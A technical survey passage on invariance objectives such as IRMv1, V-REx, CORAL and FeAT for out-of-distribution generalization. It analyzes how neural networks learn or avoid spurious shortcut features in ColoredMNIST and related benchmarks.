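Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyze a two-layer convolutional network on a model of ColoredMNIST. Each input has two patches. One contains only Gaussian noise, and the other is

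$$x_1 = y\,a\,v_1 + y\,b\,v_2.$$

The directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ represent the digit and its color. The signs $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. In every environment, $a$ is $-1$ with probability $\alpha$, while $b$ is $-1$ with probability $\beta_e$, which varies by environment. The network applies the same filters to both patches and sums the results with fixed output weights. Training changes only the filters, so their alignment with $v_1$ and $v_2$ measures how well the network has learned each feature.

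Theorem 4.1 covers ERM with two environments and a linear activation function. It assumes that the shortcut is on average more reliable than the invariant feature, that both predict the label correctly more than half the time, and that there is enough data and little noise. Under these assumptions, the network learns both features, but it learns the shortcut faster at every step.

Each example contributes to the gradient with weight $1/(1+e^{yf(x)})$, which is one half for all examples while the output $f$ is near zero. At the start of training, the invariant feature therefore grows at a speed proportional to $1 - 2\alpha$, and the shortcut at a speed proportional to the average of $1 - 2\beta_e$. With the ColoredMNIST values $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta_e = 0.1$ and $0.2$, these values are 0.5 and 0.7, so the shortcut grows faster at first.

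With enough training and data, the coefficients of the two features in the output approach their log-odds, $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$ for the digit and $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ for the color. When the two features disagree, the color decides the prediction. The network has still learned the digit, and a new last layer could in principle use it.

With a linear activation, the network computes a linear function of its input, and these final coefficients are the ones logistic regression would find. The theorem is consistent with the linear theory about the solution ERM reaches, and it adds a description of how training gets there. For nonlinear activations, Chen and colleagues sketch an extension based on an earlier result that two-layer networks behave much like linear models early in training.

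### A heavy penalty from the start

Theorem 4.2 concerns a network that starts with small random weights and a large IRMv1 penalty. The penalty soon falls almost to zero, but the network learns neither the invariant feature nor the shortcut. The theorem allows smooth nonlinear activations and any number of environments.

The trap is easiest to see in terms of the output coefficients. Let $g_c$ be the coefficient of the invariant feature and $g_s$ that of the shortcut. While both are small, the IRMv1 objective in environment $e$ is approximately

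$$\ln 2 - \tfrac12 s_e + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}s_e^2, \qquad s_e = (1-2\alpha)\,g_c + (1-2\beta_e)\,g_s.$$

This expression is lowest at $s_e = 1/\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, setting $g_c = 2/\lambda$ and $g_s = 0$ reaches this minimum in every environment, however many there are. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 10^8$ in their simulations, which makes $g_c$ about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. The resulting predictor does not use the shortcut, and it barely uses any other feature.

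A better solution exists at $g_c = 1.10$ and $g_s = 0$, where the penalty is also zero but the logistic loss is 0.56 per environment instead of 0.69. But along the direct path from zero to this solution, the gradient inside the penalty reaches a size of 0.064. Squaring this and multiplying by $10^8$ gives a penalty of about 400,000 per environment, a barrier that gradient descent will not climb. Even without a shortcut, with the digit as the only feature, the barrier would appear once $\lambda$ exceeded about 16.

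The linear-Gaussian theorems do not predict that a network will fail by outputting zero, because that predictor's ordinary loss is too high for it to be the best solution. More environments would not prevent this failure, but a smaller penalty, or one introduced later in training, might. The failure is easy to recognize because the network performs at chance even on its training data, where a network that relies on a shortcut does well. Huh and Baidya observed that the IRMv1 penalty often drove networks to output zero, which fits this explanation.

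In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang and colleagues use ideas from the physics of phase transitions to describe how the solution changes with penalty strength, without following training over time.

### Adding the penalty after ordinary training

In Proposition 4.3, once ERM has trained a network to convergence, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the shortcut.

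At the ERM solution, the gradients for the pooled data are zero, but those for the separate environments are not. With the ColoredMNIST values and unlimited data, the gradient inside the IRMv1 penalty is about $-0.058$ in the environment where the color is wrong 10% of the time. A larger output would lower the loss there, because color is more reliable than in the pooled data. In the other environment, the gradient is $+0.058$, and a smaller output would lower the loss. Reducing both squared gradients requires less reliance on color. A small step on the penalty lowers the color coefficient about 1.9 times as much as it raises the digit coefficient.

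The proof covers only one step, one pair of environments and a linear activation. In simulations with 2,500 examples per environment, the predicted pattern continued over many steps, with the invariant feature strengthening and the shortcut weakening. The result may explain why the amount of ERM pretraining strongly affects IRMv1's accuracy on ColoredMNIST.

IRMv1 may not strengthen an invariant feature that ERM has barely learned. According to Corollary 4.4, the next IRMv1 step weakens such a feature further if the network has already learned the shortcut. The direction of that step also depends on how strongly the network has learned the shortcut. With a dominant penalty and the same environments, the step weakens the invariant feature when the color coefficient is 1 but strengthens it when the coefficient is 1.73.

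ERM would not leave this network in such a state, since the digit feature initially grows about 70% as fast as the color feature. Chen and colleagues are concerned with harder cases, in which the invariant feature is much less predictive or the architecture makes it hard to learn. They conclude that ERM's features can limit any invariance objective applied afterwards.

### Testing the feature bottleneck

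Chen and colleagues developed Feature Augmented Training (FeAT) to learn better features before training with an invariance objective. After each round, FeAT divides the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. The next round trains on the misclassified examples to find new features, while a second loss term preserves accuracy on the others.

One experiment compared FeAT with ERM on two versions of ColoredMNIST, using a four-layer network and ten random seeds. In the original version's training data, color predicts the label more reliably than the digit does. In the other version, the digit is the more reliable feature. The table gives accuracy on the test environment. "Frozen" means the invariance objective could train only a new last layer.

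| Data and objective | ERM features, frozen | ERM features, not frozen | FeAT features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit wrong 25% of the time, IRMv1 | 59.8% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Digit wrong 25% of the time, V-REx | 66.0% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| Digit wrong 10% of the time, IRMv1 | 73.8% | 76.9% | 82.3% |
| Digit wrong 10% of the time, V-REx | 81.2% | 83.5% | 84.7% |

The initial features clearly matter, because the objectives and data are the same in each row. But both objectives did better when they could also change ERM's features, so those features don't strictly limit performance. Part of that gain may come from choosing how long to pretrain, since pretraining length varied only for the unfrozen networks.

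Extra rounds of FeAT can lower test accuracy. On the original ColoredMNIST, test accuracy was 11% after the first round, 71% after the second and 10% after the third. Accuracy on the examples reserved for preserving old features also fell in the third round, from 88% to 44%, and this drop can be used to decide when to stop without looking at test data.

The gains were smaller on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts in real data. With IRMv1, replacing ERM's features with FeAT's raised the score on five datasets by 0.6 to 2.3 points and lowered it slightly on the sixth. Several of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The largest effect came without any invariance penalty, on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. FeAT followed by ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.1% there, up from 55.5% for ERM alone and almost as high as the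 68.8% for IRMv1 on ERM's features.

### Over-invariance

A network can also avoid the shortcut but lose some of the invariant features. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this over-invariance in *DivIL*. They define a subset of the invariant features as over-invariant if it predicts the label as well as the full set does in training but not in testing. For instance, a network might learn to recognize cows by their heads alone and fail when a test photograph hides the head.

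One explanation for why the network drops features is that training uses too few diverse environments and too strong a penalty. With only a few environments, the network may never need the features it has dropped. A strong penalty also discourages features that seem to differ slightly between environments, even if the difference is only noise. The linear-Gaussian model does not have this problem with unlimited data and enough environments, because IRM's best solution then uses all the invariant features.

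To look for over-invariance, Wang and colleagues trained IRMv1 and V-REx on artificial Gaussian data with eight invariant and eight environmental dimensions, using a two-layer ReLU featurizer. They set all inputs to zero except one group of invariant features and measured the size of the featurizer's output. Some groups produced much weaker outputs than others.

Unequal outputs alone do not prove that the penalty caused them. All the invariant features had a mean of 10 for positive examples, but their standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 5. The optimal invariant predictor weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so even it would give the least noisy features 2,500 times the weight of the noisiest.

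The ColoredMNIST results are more persuasive. On gray test digits, where only shape could help, a network trained with ERM reached 70.7% accuracy and one trained with IRM reached 66.7%. The IRM penalty reduced the use of color, since accuracy with reversed colors rose from 14.2% to 65.3%, but the network also became somewhat worse at using shape. V-REx scored 69.0% on gray digits, and Fishr, which matches gradient variances across environments, scored 70.4%, so the loss of useful features seems to depend on the objective.

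DivIL adds a contrastive loss, which brings together the features of two altered versions of the same example and separates those of different examples. It also masks some feature dimensions. On ColoredMNIST with reversed colors, it improved IRM by 1.1 points, V-REx by 0.5 and Fishr by 0.1, all within the variation between runs.

The improvement was larger in a language task, where a GPT-2 model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was trained on one collection of sentence pairs and tested on two sets from another. On the first test set, accuracy was 54.7% with ERM, 55.5% with IRM and 59.2% with DivIL. On the second, DivIL led ERM by only 1.1 points. Without its invariance loss, DivIL still scored 57.1% on the first set, so it kept about half of its advantage over ERM. The contrastive loss may simply help training, whether or not over-invariance was the problem.

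### Batches from one environment at a time

Changing the batches can sometimes remove a shortcut without any penalty. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, prove this for matrix sensing, the task of recovering an unknown matrix from linear measurements. In environment $e$, the measurements follow

$$y = \langle X, A^\star\rangle + \langle X, A^{(e)}\rangle,$$

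where $X$ is a known measurement matrix and the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The matrix $A^\star$ is the same everywhere, while $A^{(e)}$ is a shortcut that changes with the environment. The learner fits a matrix of the form $UU^\top$, starting from a very small $U$. This also describes a two-layer network that squares the output of each hidden unit and adds the results, so the theory covers one simple kind of nonlinear network.

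If every batch mixes data from all environments, gradient descent learns $A^\star$ plus the average shortcut, which is the best fit to the pooled data. Xu and colleagues prove this for a case where the average shortcut is as strong as the invariant signal. The estimate is never close to $A^\star$ during training, so stopping early would not help. If each batch instead comes from one randomly chosen environment and the steps are large enough, the same model recovers $A^\star$ with high probability, although nothing in the loss or the model explicitly encourages invariance.

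While $U$ is small, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies its invariant part by about $1 + \eta$ and its shortcut part by about $1 + \eta s$, where $s$ is the strength of the shortcut in the current environment. If $\eta = 0.05$ and two equally likely environments have $s = 9$ and $s = -7$, the average strength is 1, so with pooled batches both parts grow by about 5% per step.

With separate batches, the shortcut part is multiplied by 1.45 in one environment and 0.65 in the other. One step in each multiplies it by $1.45 \times 0.65 \approx 0.94$, so it shrinks by about 3% per step on average, while the invariant part still grows by 5%. With a step size of 0.01, the factors would be 1.09 and 0.93, and the shortcut would grow because their product is 1.01. Small steps average out the differences between environments, much as pooling does.

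The theorem therefore requires the shortcut's strength to vary a great deal compared with its average. For every shortcut direction $i$, the condition is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_e(s_i)}{1 + |\mathbb{E}_e[s_i]|} > M_2,$$

where $M_2$ must be larger than a fixed multiple of $M_1$, an upper bound on the size of any $s_i$. The shortcut directions must also be nearly perpendicular to the invariant ones and interact only weakly with one another. The step size has to lie between $24/M_2$ and $1/(64M_1)$. That is possible only if $M_2$ is more than 1,536 times $M_1$, and since the variance cannot exceed $M_1^2$, some shortcut must be over 1,536 times as strong as the invariant signal.

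These constants are far from tight. In simulations with two environments of strength $1+M$ and $1-M$ and a step size of 0.05, training eliminated the shortcut once $M$ reached about 5. By the multiplication argument, the shortcut shrinks only when $M$ exceeds about 6.4, but slightly below that value it grows so slowly that the model can finish learning the invariant part first. In another simulation, with three invariant and two shortcut directions, the model learned both kinds of signal from pooled batches but only the invariant kind from single-environment batches.

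The condition does not compare the number of environments with the number of shortcut directions. Two environments can be enough for many directions if the strength of each direction varies enough, whereas IRM has the threshold $E > d_e$. This does not contradict Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which uses a different data model. But it does mean that a network could avoid a shortcut with fewer environments than that threshold requires, because of how its training algorithm orders the data.

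The requirement on variation is restrictive because the shortcut has to reverse in some of the training environments. If its strength is positive in every environment, every multiplication enlarges it, and separate batches cannot make it shrink. In ColoredMNIST, color favors the same label in both training environments, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect single-environment batches to remove the shortcut. The theorem also needs steps that alternate between environments. Ordinary training shuffles all the data together, and IRM adds up the losses from all environments at each step, so neither normally produces them.

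## Experiments that run the same data through linear models and neural networks

The most direct way to see whether a result about linear models holds for neural networks is to train both on the same data. Wang and colleagues did this for thirteen training objectives in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*. They derived how each objective should act on a shortcut in a two-parameter model, then tried the same objectives in small networks. There is less evidence on whether the environment threshold carries over, because the studies that vary the number of environments use linear predictors.

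### A shortcut in a model with two parameters

The model has a single feature $X$ and predicts $\hat Y = \beta X$, with $\beta = w\theta$. Here $w$ is a one-number featurizer and $\theta$ is the last layer. With squared error, the training objective is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{m}{2}\beta^2 - a\beta \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\left(w^2 + \theta^2\right) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\left(\lambda_2 w^2 + \lambda_4 w^2\theta^2\right).$$

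Here $a$ is the average of $XY$, which measures how well the feature predicts the label, $m$ is the average of $X^2$, and $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The number $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments and is zero for an invariant feature. The coefficients $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ set the strengths of two invariance penalties, which are quadratic and quartic in the parameters, respectively.

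When $w$ is small, the best $\theta$ is about $aw/\mu$. Substituting this leaves

$$\frac12\left(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma - \frac{a^2}{\mu}\right)w^2.$$

If the bracket is negative, moving $w$ away from zero lowers the objective, so the model learns the feature. If it is positive, zero is the best value. The sign changes at the critical strength

$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma}.$$

The quartic penalty does not appear in this approximation, because it is much smaller than the other terms when both parameters are small. It cannot stop the model from starting to learn a shortcut and can only limit how far the learning goes. The exact solution is

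$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left(0,\ |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\right)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

In one of the settings that Wang and colleagues use, $a = 0.5$, $m = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, so the critical strength is $1.25 - 0.2 = 1.05$. The weight $\beta$ on the shortcut then depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty strength | Quadratic penalty only | Quartic penalty only |
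|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

The mathematics is the same as in Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes how a magnet loses its magnetization at a critical temperature. The strength of the quadratic penalty corresponds to the temperature, and the learned feature corresponds to the magnetization.

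The critical strength depends on weight decay as well as on the data. Halving the weight decay $\mu$ to 0.1 raises the critical strength from 1.05 to 2.4. Without weight decay there is no critical strength, because the model could avoid the penalty by making $w$ very small and $\theta$ very large, which leaves $\beta$ unchanged.

Training also slows down near the critical strength. In this example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.03 takes about 5,900 steps to shrink small leftover values of $w$ and $\theta$ by 90% at a strength of 1.15, compared with about 880 at a strength of 2.1. A model can therefore still rely on a shortcut when training ends, even though the best solution of its objective does not.

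### Where the established objectives fall

Wang and colleagues expanded each objective in powers of $w$ and $\theta$ to find its lowest-order penalty.

| Objective | Lowest-order penalty | Predicted effect on a shortcut as the penalty grows |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL, matching means and covariances | Quadratic | Disappears at a finite strength |
| CORAL, matching covariances only | Quartic | Shrinks steadily but never reaches zero |
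| V-REx | Quartic, if predicting zero is equally costly in all environments | Shrinks steadily, with small irregularities |
| IRMv1 | Quartic, followed by a negative sixth-order term | May rise and fall, with sharp drops at large strengths |
| GroupDRO, which gives more weight to environments with a high loss | None; changes the weights in the ordinary loss | Shrinks at first, then may level off above zero |

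The two versions of CORAL differ because the mean of the feature $wX$ is proportional to $w$, while its variance is proportional to $w^2$. Squaring the differences between environments therefore gives a penalty that is quadratic in $w$ for means and quartic for variances. The quadratic part penalizes the shortcut only if the shortcut's mean changes between environments. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues with balanced labels, every feature has mean zero in every environment, so that part would be zero.

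Let $c_e$ be the average of $XY$ in environment $e$ and $q_e$ the average of $X^2$. The IRMv1 penalty is the average of $(c_e\beta - q_e\beta^2)^2$ over environments. While $\beta$ is small, this is roughly the average of $c_e^2\beta^2$, which is just as large for an invariant feature as for a shortcut of the same strength. The corresponding term in V-REx contains the variance of $c_e$ instead, which is zero for an invariant feature. For an invariant feature, the IRMv1 penalty falls back to zero only at the full regression coefficient, $\beta = c/q$. This is a simpler version of the problem that Chen, Huang and colleagues found in two-layer networks, where a heavy penalty from the start prevents the network from learning anything. In a controlled study, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021, *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*) also found that small changes to the optimal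 regressor could make IRMv1 unstable.

The condition on V-REx matters too, because if the loss from predicting zero differs between environments, V-REx gains a quadratic term that can have either sign. In the three-variable regression from the first section, the noisier environment also has the larger average of $X_2Y$, so this term favors the shortcut. That fits the earlier finding that V-REx favors the shortcut there at every penalty strength.

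To check the critical strengths, Wang and colleagues trained the two-parameter model in 52 settings and, without using the formula, estimated the strength at which the feature disappeared. In 24 settings they had too few usable points for an estimate. They show 20 of the other 28 estimates, and those 20 follow the formula.

### From the linear model to ReLU networks

The comparison with networks used data with six features: one invariant, one shortcut and four of pure noise. Across the four training environments, the shortcut's coefficient on the label ranged from 0.4 to 1.2, and the shortcut's average also shifted independently of the label. The coefficient was $-0.2$ in one test environment and $-1.4$ in the other. With four training environments and one shortcut dimension, the data are above the environment threshold, so a shortage of environments cannot explain a failure here.

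In the linear model, each feature had its own $w$ and $\theta$. Strong penalties damaged the invariant feature much sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192 because of sampling noise. The invariant feature has the same true mean everywhere, but its sample means differ a little, so mean matching penalizes it as if it varied. Before training, Wang and colleagues measured this apparent variation as an average $\gamma$ of 0.029 for the smaller samples and 0.0005 for the larger ones. By the critical-strength formula, mean matching should remove the invariant feature at a strength of about 56 with 256 examples and about 3,000 with 8,192, and the shortcut at about 0.6 in both cases. More data therefore widens the range of strengths that remove the shortcut and keep the invariant feature.

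Here the model is far too small to memorize its training set, and the penalty is effective but acts against the wrong feature. This differs from malign overfitting, where the penalty stops working because the model has memorized the training set.

Wang and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 32 units on the same 8,192-example datasets. They measured how strongly the output responded to small changes in each input. The main types of path seen in the linear models persisted. Objectives with a quadratic penalty suppressed the shortcut at a finite penalty strength, while those with a quartic penalty reduced it gradually but did not eliminate it.

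Neither the strengths at which these changes happened nor the behavior under very strong penalties carried over. Objectives with important higher-order terms behaved differently across networks. Part of the shift in scale may come from weight decay, which was 0.05 instead of 0.2 in the networks with two and three hidden layers. That difference alone would roughly quadruple the shortcut's critical strength in the two-parameter model.

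These networks had at most about 2,400 parameters and 32,768 training examples, so they could not have memorized noisy data. The experiment tests what happens when the predictor becomes nonlinear, but does not include the large models for which the finite-sample theory predicts the worst failures.

Another experiment shows that having enough environments does not guarantee success even in the linear model. Two features each shifted with the environment, but in opposite directions, so that only their sum was stable:

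$$X_1 = 0.6\,Y + \zeta_e + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = -\zeta_e + \varepsilon_2.$$

Penalizing each feature separately destroyed both the shortcut and this useful pair. Penalizing the right combinations of features preserved the pair, but Wang and colleagues had to build in the true pattern of shifts, which a finite set of training environments does not generally reveal. None of the established objectives consistently kept the pair and removed the shortcut. This is a concern for deep networks, whose individual features often have no stable meaning.

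### Handwritten digits with a corner marker

In an image version of the test, the network had to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, with 25% of the labels flipped. A bright marker in the corner agreed with the label in 83% to 87% of training images, depending on the environment, but in 15% of test images. The network had two hidden layers of 390 units.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of assigning digits to the four environments. In one, every environment contained the same 43,370 training digits with the same flipped labels, and only the markers differed. In the other, each environment had its own 10,840 digits, matched across environments for digit class and flipped labels, and approximately for average appearance.

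The table shows selected points on the paths, averaged over five runs. Marker reliance is the average change in output when the marker appears or disappears, relative to ERM. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The digit score uses the true digit class and averages out the marker. The test score uses the noisy labels, so a perfect digit classifier would reach about 0.75.

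| Digits across environments | Objective | Marker reliance | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | CORAL, means and covariances | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.731 |
| Same | V-REx | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same | Fishr | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
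| Different | Fishr, ten times stronger | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When the digits were the same everywhere, several objectives almost eliminated reliance on the marker without harming digit recognition. Whether the penalty was quadratic or quartic hardly mattered, since a strong enough quartic penalty left less than 1% of the original reliance. IRMv1 did worse and began to harm digit recognition earlier.

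When the environments used different digits, it became much harder to reduce reliance on the marker while keeping the digit information. CORAL varied widely between runs, and some runs lost most of the digit information. Both versions had almost the same total number of distinct training digits, so an overall shortage of images cannot be the reason. However, the environments now differed slightly in their digits, and each had fewer examples. The linear model loses its invariant feature for the same reason when samples are small, so this is some of the better evidence that a cause of failure carries over. It is still indirect, because nobody measured how much of the penalty on the network came from chance differences between digits.

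Finding a good strength also required measuring reliance on the marker, which is possible only when the experimenter knows the shortcut.

The theory assumes that the predictive features are identifiable and does not address how a network finds them. The MNIST network had to learn digit shapes from pixels, but both the digits and the marker are easy to learn. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about tasks where the invariant feature is hard to find.

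### Varying the number of environments

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) designed six small problems for checking invariance objectives. Three are basic, and the other three are copies in which a fixed rotation mixes the features. The default version has five invariant dimensions, five shortcut dimensions and three environments with 10,000 examples each. For the test data, they shuffled the shortcut features among examples, which removes the link between those features and the label.

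One problem closely resembles the classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With three environments, IRMv1 misclassified about 49% of test examples and ERM about 48%, while a model trained on shuffled shortcuts made almost no errors. Aubin and colleagues also varied the number of environments from two to ten. IRMv1 came close to the best possible error at about six environments, one more than the number of shortcut dimensions, as the threshold theorem predicts. Rotating the features did not affect IRMv1's performance. With three environments, adding shortcut dimensions made every method perform worse.

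Each new environment also added 10,000 examples, but a linear model with ten inputs hardly needs them, so the extra data probably do not explain the improvement. Aubin and colleagues selected settings by validation error on data that still contained the shortcut. This favors weak penalties and may have contributed to the failures with three environments.

The other two problems do not follow the threshold. The regression problem extends the three-variable example to more dimensions. IRMv1 did well there with only three environments, and adding shortcut dimensions did not hurt its performance. Its mean squared error averaged 11.2, compared with 13.4 for ERM and 10.4 for the model trained on shuffled shortcuts.

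A short calculation explains why. Take any linear rule $f$, and let $u$ be its weights on the effects of the label. The IRMv1 penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[fY]$. In this problem, all the variances and covariances scale with the noise level $\sigma_e^2$, except for a fixed noise of variance 1 in the effects. The condition therefore has the form

$$\sigma_e^2 K + \|u\|^2 = 0,$$

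where $K$ depends on the rule but not on the environment. Two different noise levels force $u = 0$, however many effects there are. The threshold $E > d_e$ thus depends on how the environments vary, even among linear models with Gaussian noise.

The third problem imitates classifying cows on grass and camels on sand. The invariant features determine the label completely but are 100 times smaller than the background features, so using them takes very large weights. IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM, and adding environments did not fix this. Ahuja and colleagues also found that extra environments did not help IRM when the invariant features determine the label. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) repeated four of the classification tests with two to ten environments, again using linear predictors.

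In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen and colleagues tested settings below the threshold. Their Gaussian data had 3 invariant dimensions, 32 shortcut dimensions and between 3 and 15 environments, with 1,000 examples in each environment. Their method, iterative feature matching (IFM), matches features across successive groups of environments. It had the highest test accuracy when the methods were compared on the same number of environments. CORAL also needed far fewer environments than IRM and ERM.

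Their network experiment, Noised MNIST, added a row of 28 noise pixels to each digit image. The average noise pattern for a digit was the same in every training environment, but its covariance changed. At test time the noise no longer matched the digit. All the networks used 12 environments. Chen and colleagues tuned every method by its test accuracy, so these figures are generous to all of them:

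| Method | One layer | Three layers, narrowing to 24 units | Three layers of 24 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6% | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 59.0% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| CORAL on the last layer | 69.1% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| CORAL on all layers | 69.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

IRM's failure to improve on ERM fits the prediction for 12 environments and 28 shortcut dimensions. But it is only weak evidence that having too few environments caused the failure, because the theorem requires linearly independent means, and here the average noise for each digit is the same in every environment. The experiment also cannot show whether IRM would improve on ERM with more than 28 environments, because the number was fixed at 12.

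Chen and colleagues did not apply IFM directly to neural networks. IFM matches features before measuring how well they predict the label, and they expected this first stage to find uninformative features in a network. They kept only the idea of matching features at several layers, and trained the network to classify at the same time.

None of these studies varied the number of environments for a trained deep network, so the predicted scaling of the threshold remains untested in deep networks. A test on noised MNIST could keep the 60,000 images fixed while varying the number of environments from 3 to 60 and the number of noise pixels. The average noise patterns would also have to differ between environments. If the theorem carries over, the number of environments at which IRM recovers should change with the number of noise pixels.

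### Environment diversity and sample size

More environments help in two ways: they can reveal new directions of variation, and they usually add examples. Zhou and colleagues separate these effects in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. They consider $d$ features in total, $k$ of which are invariant, and let $\gamma$ stand for the diversity of the environments. In this model, $\gamma$ is the largest difference between two environments in how strongly any one shortcut feature follows the prediction from the invariant features. Up to a constant, finding the invariant features then takes

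$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

examples per environment. Well below this number, no method can reliably find the invariant features. Well above it, the best possible method can, and its squared error keeps falling in proportion to $1/n$. Doubling the diversity cuts the required sample to a quarter.

Multiplying by $E$ gives the total number of examples, which is proportional to $k(d-k)/\gamma^2$ and does not depend on the number of environments. By this formula, 10 environments with 1,000 examples each are as useful as 50 with 200 each, if they are equally diverse. But the formula applies only if the environments vary in every shortcut direction, which again requires at least one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions. The formula also describes the best possible method, and IRMv1 can do worse because dividing the same examples among more environments makes its penalty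 noisier.

On artificial data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. With 4 invariant features out of 20, random guessing would also get 20%. Using ten times as many examples per environment raised the share from 70% to 100%. Exhaustive search reached the same accuracy with up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method, which is consistent with the conditional computational barrier that Zhou and colleagues prove.

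For networks, they estimate diversity from the last hidden layer of a model trained with ERM. They compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and take the difference between the highest and lowest values. The diversity measure is the median of these differences across features. The table compares it with worst-group accuracy, going from the low-diversity setting to the high-diversity one.

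| Dataset | Diversity measure | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 0.12 → 0.45 | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% |
| CelebA | 0.18 → 0.38 | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 → 0.42 | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% |

The measure rises with accuracy, but this is poor evidence for the theory. Zhou and colleagues created the "high diversity" settings on CelebA and Waterbirds by reducing the shared bias toward the shortcut from 0.9 to 0, which makes the task easier for any method. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds, whereas more informative environments should have increased it.

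ColoredMNIST is a fairer test because the experimenters changed how much the link between color and label differed between environments. IRM's lead over ERM grew only from 7 points in the low-diversity setting to 8 in the high-diversity one. The 7-point lead is puzzling because the low-diversity setting had $\gamma = 0$, which makes the environments identical. Identical environments contain no information about which feature is invariant, so IRM's advantage there must have another source, such as a general regularizing effect of the penalty. The diversity measure in that setting was 0.12 instead of zero, which suggests that sampling noise contributes to the measure.

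The results for sample size are similar. On ColoredMNIST with $\gamma = 0.4$, increasing the training set from 500 to 2,000 images raised IRM's test accuracy from 72% to 91% and ERM's from 69% to 90%. A network trained on grayscale images, which cannot use color, improved from 82% to 93%. Both methods probably just became better at recognizing digits, because IRM should have gained more than ERM if the larger sample had mainly helped it identify the invariant feature.

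## Experiments with planted shortcuts in image and text networks

Some experiments add an artificial shortcut to real images or text. The researchers set how well the shortcut predicts the label in each environment, then reverse that relationship at test time to see how much a network relies on it. Nearly all of these experiments have two training environments, and "IRM" here means the practical version, IRMv1.

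### ColoredMNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on ColoredMNIST, which later became the standard test for invariance objectives. They made it from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in three steps:

1. Give digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Color each image red for label 1 or green for label 0, but use the wrong color for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

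The digit's shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Color predicts it correctly 85% of the time on average across the training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

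The ERM network relied mostly on color. Its training accuracy was above 85%, the most that any rule based on digit class and color can reach, so it had also memorized some images. The IRM network relied on color much less, and its accuracy was within about six points of that of the network trained without color.

### Pretraining and the penalty schedule

This success depended on careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) lists the settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials. The penalty had its full weight of about 91,000 only after 190 training steps, so training was close to ordinary until then.

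Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, showed how much ERM pretraining matters. They tested nine methods, including IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, with 0 to 250 epochs of pretraining and five penalty weights. Without pretraining, every method failed at every weight. IRMv1 reached 54.0% test accuracy without pretraining and 68.9% with the best amount of it, and V-REx reached 53.1% and 69.3%. Too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. They chose the penalty weight, the length of pretraining and the stopping point by test accuracy, so even the higher accuracies are optimistic.

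Accuracy near 50% from random initialization fits the theory of two-layer networks, in which a heavy penalty at the start of training keeps the network from learning any feature.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou also started six methods from a network that had learned from images without the color shortcut. They used the largest penalty weight for each method, but test accuracy fell as training went on. They suggest that the constraints may also allow solutions that use color, or that the penalties may be too weak to enforce the constraints.

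For IRMv1, misleading zero-penalty rules are an unlikely cause, because the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST has none at this level of label noise. However, that calculation uses squared error, while these networks minimized cross-entropy. Memorization is another possible cause, since it can make the training penalty vanish, and the network has about 306,000 parameters but was trained on only 50,000 images.

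### Is the objective or the optimizer at fault?
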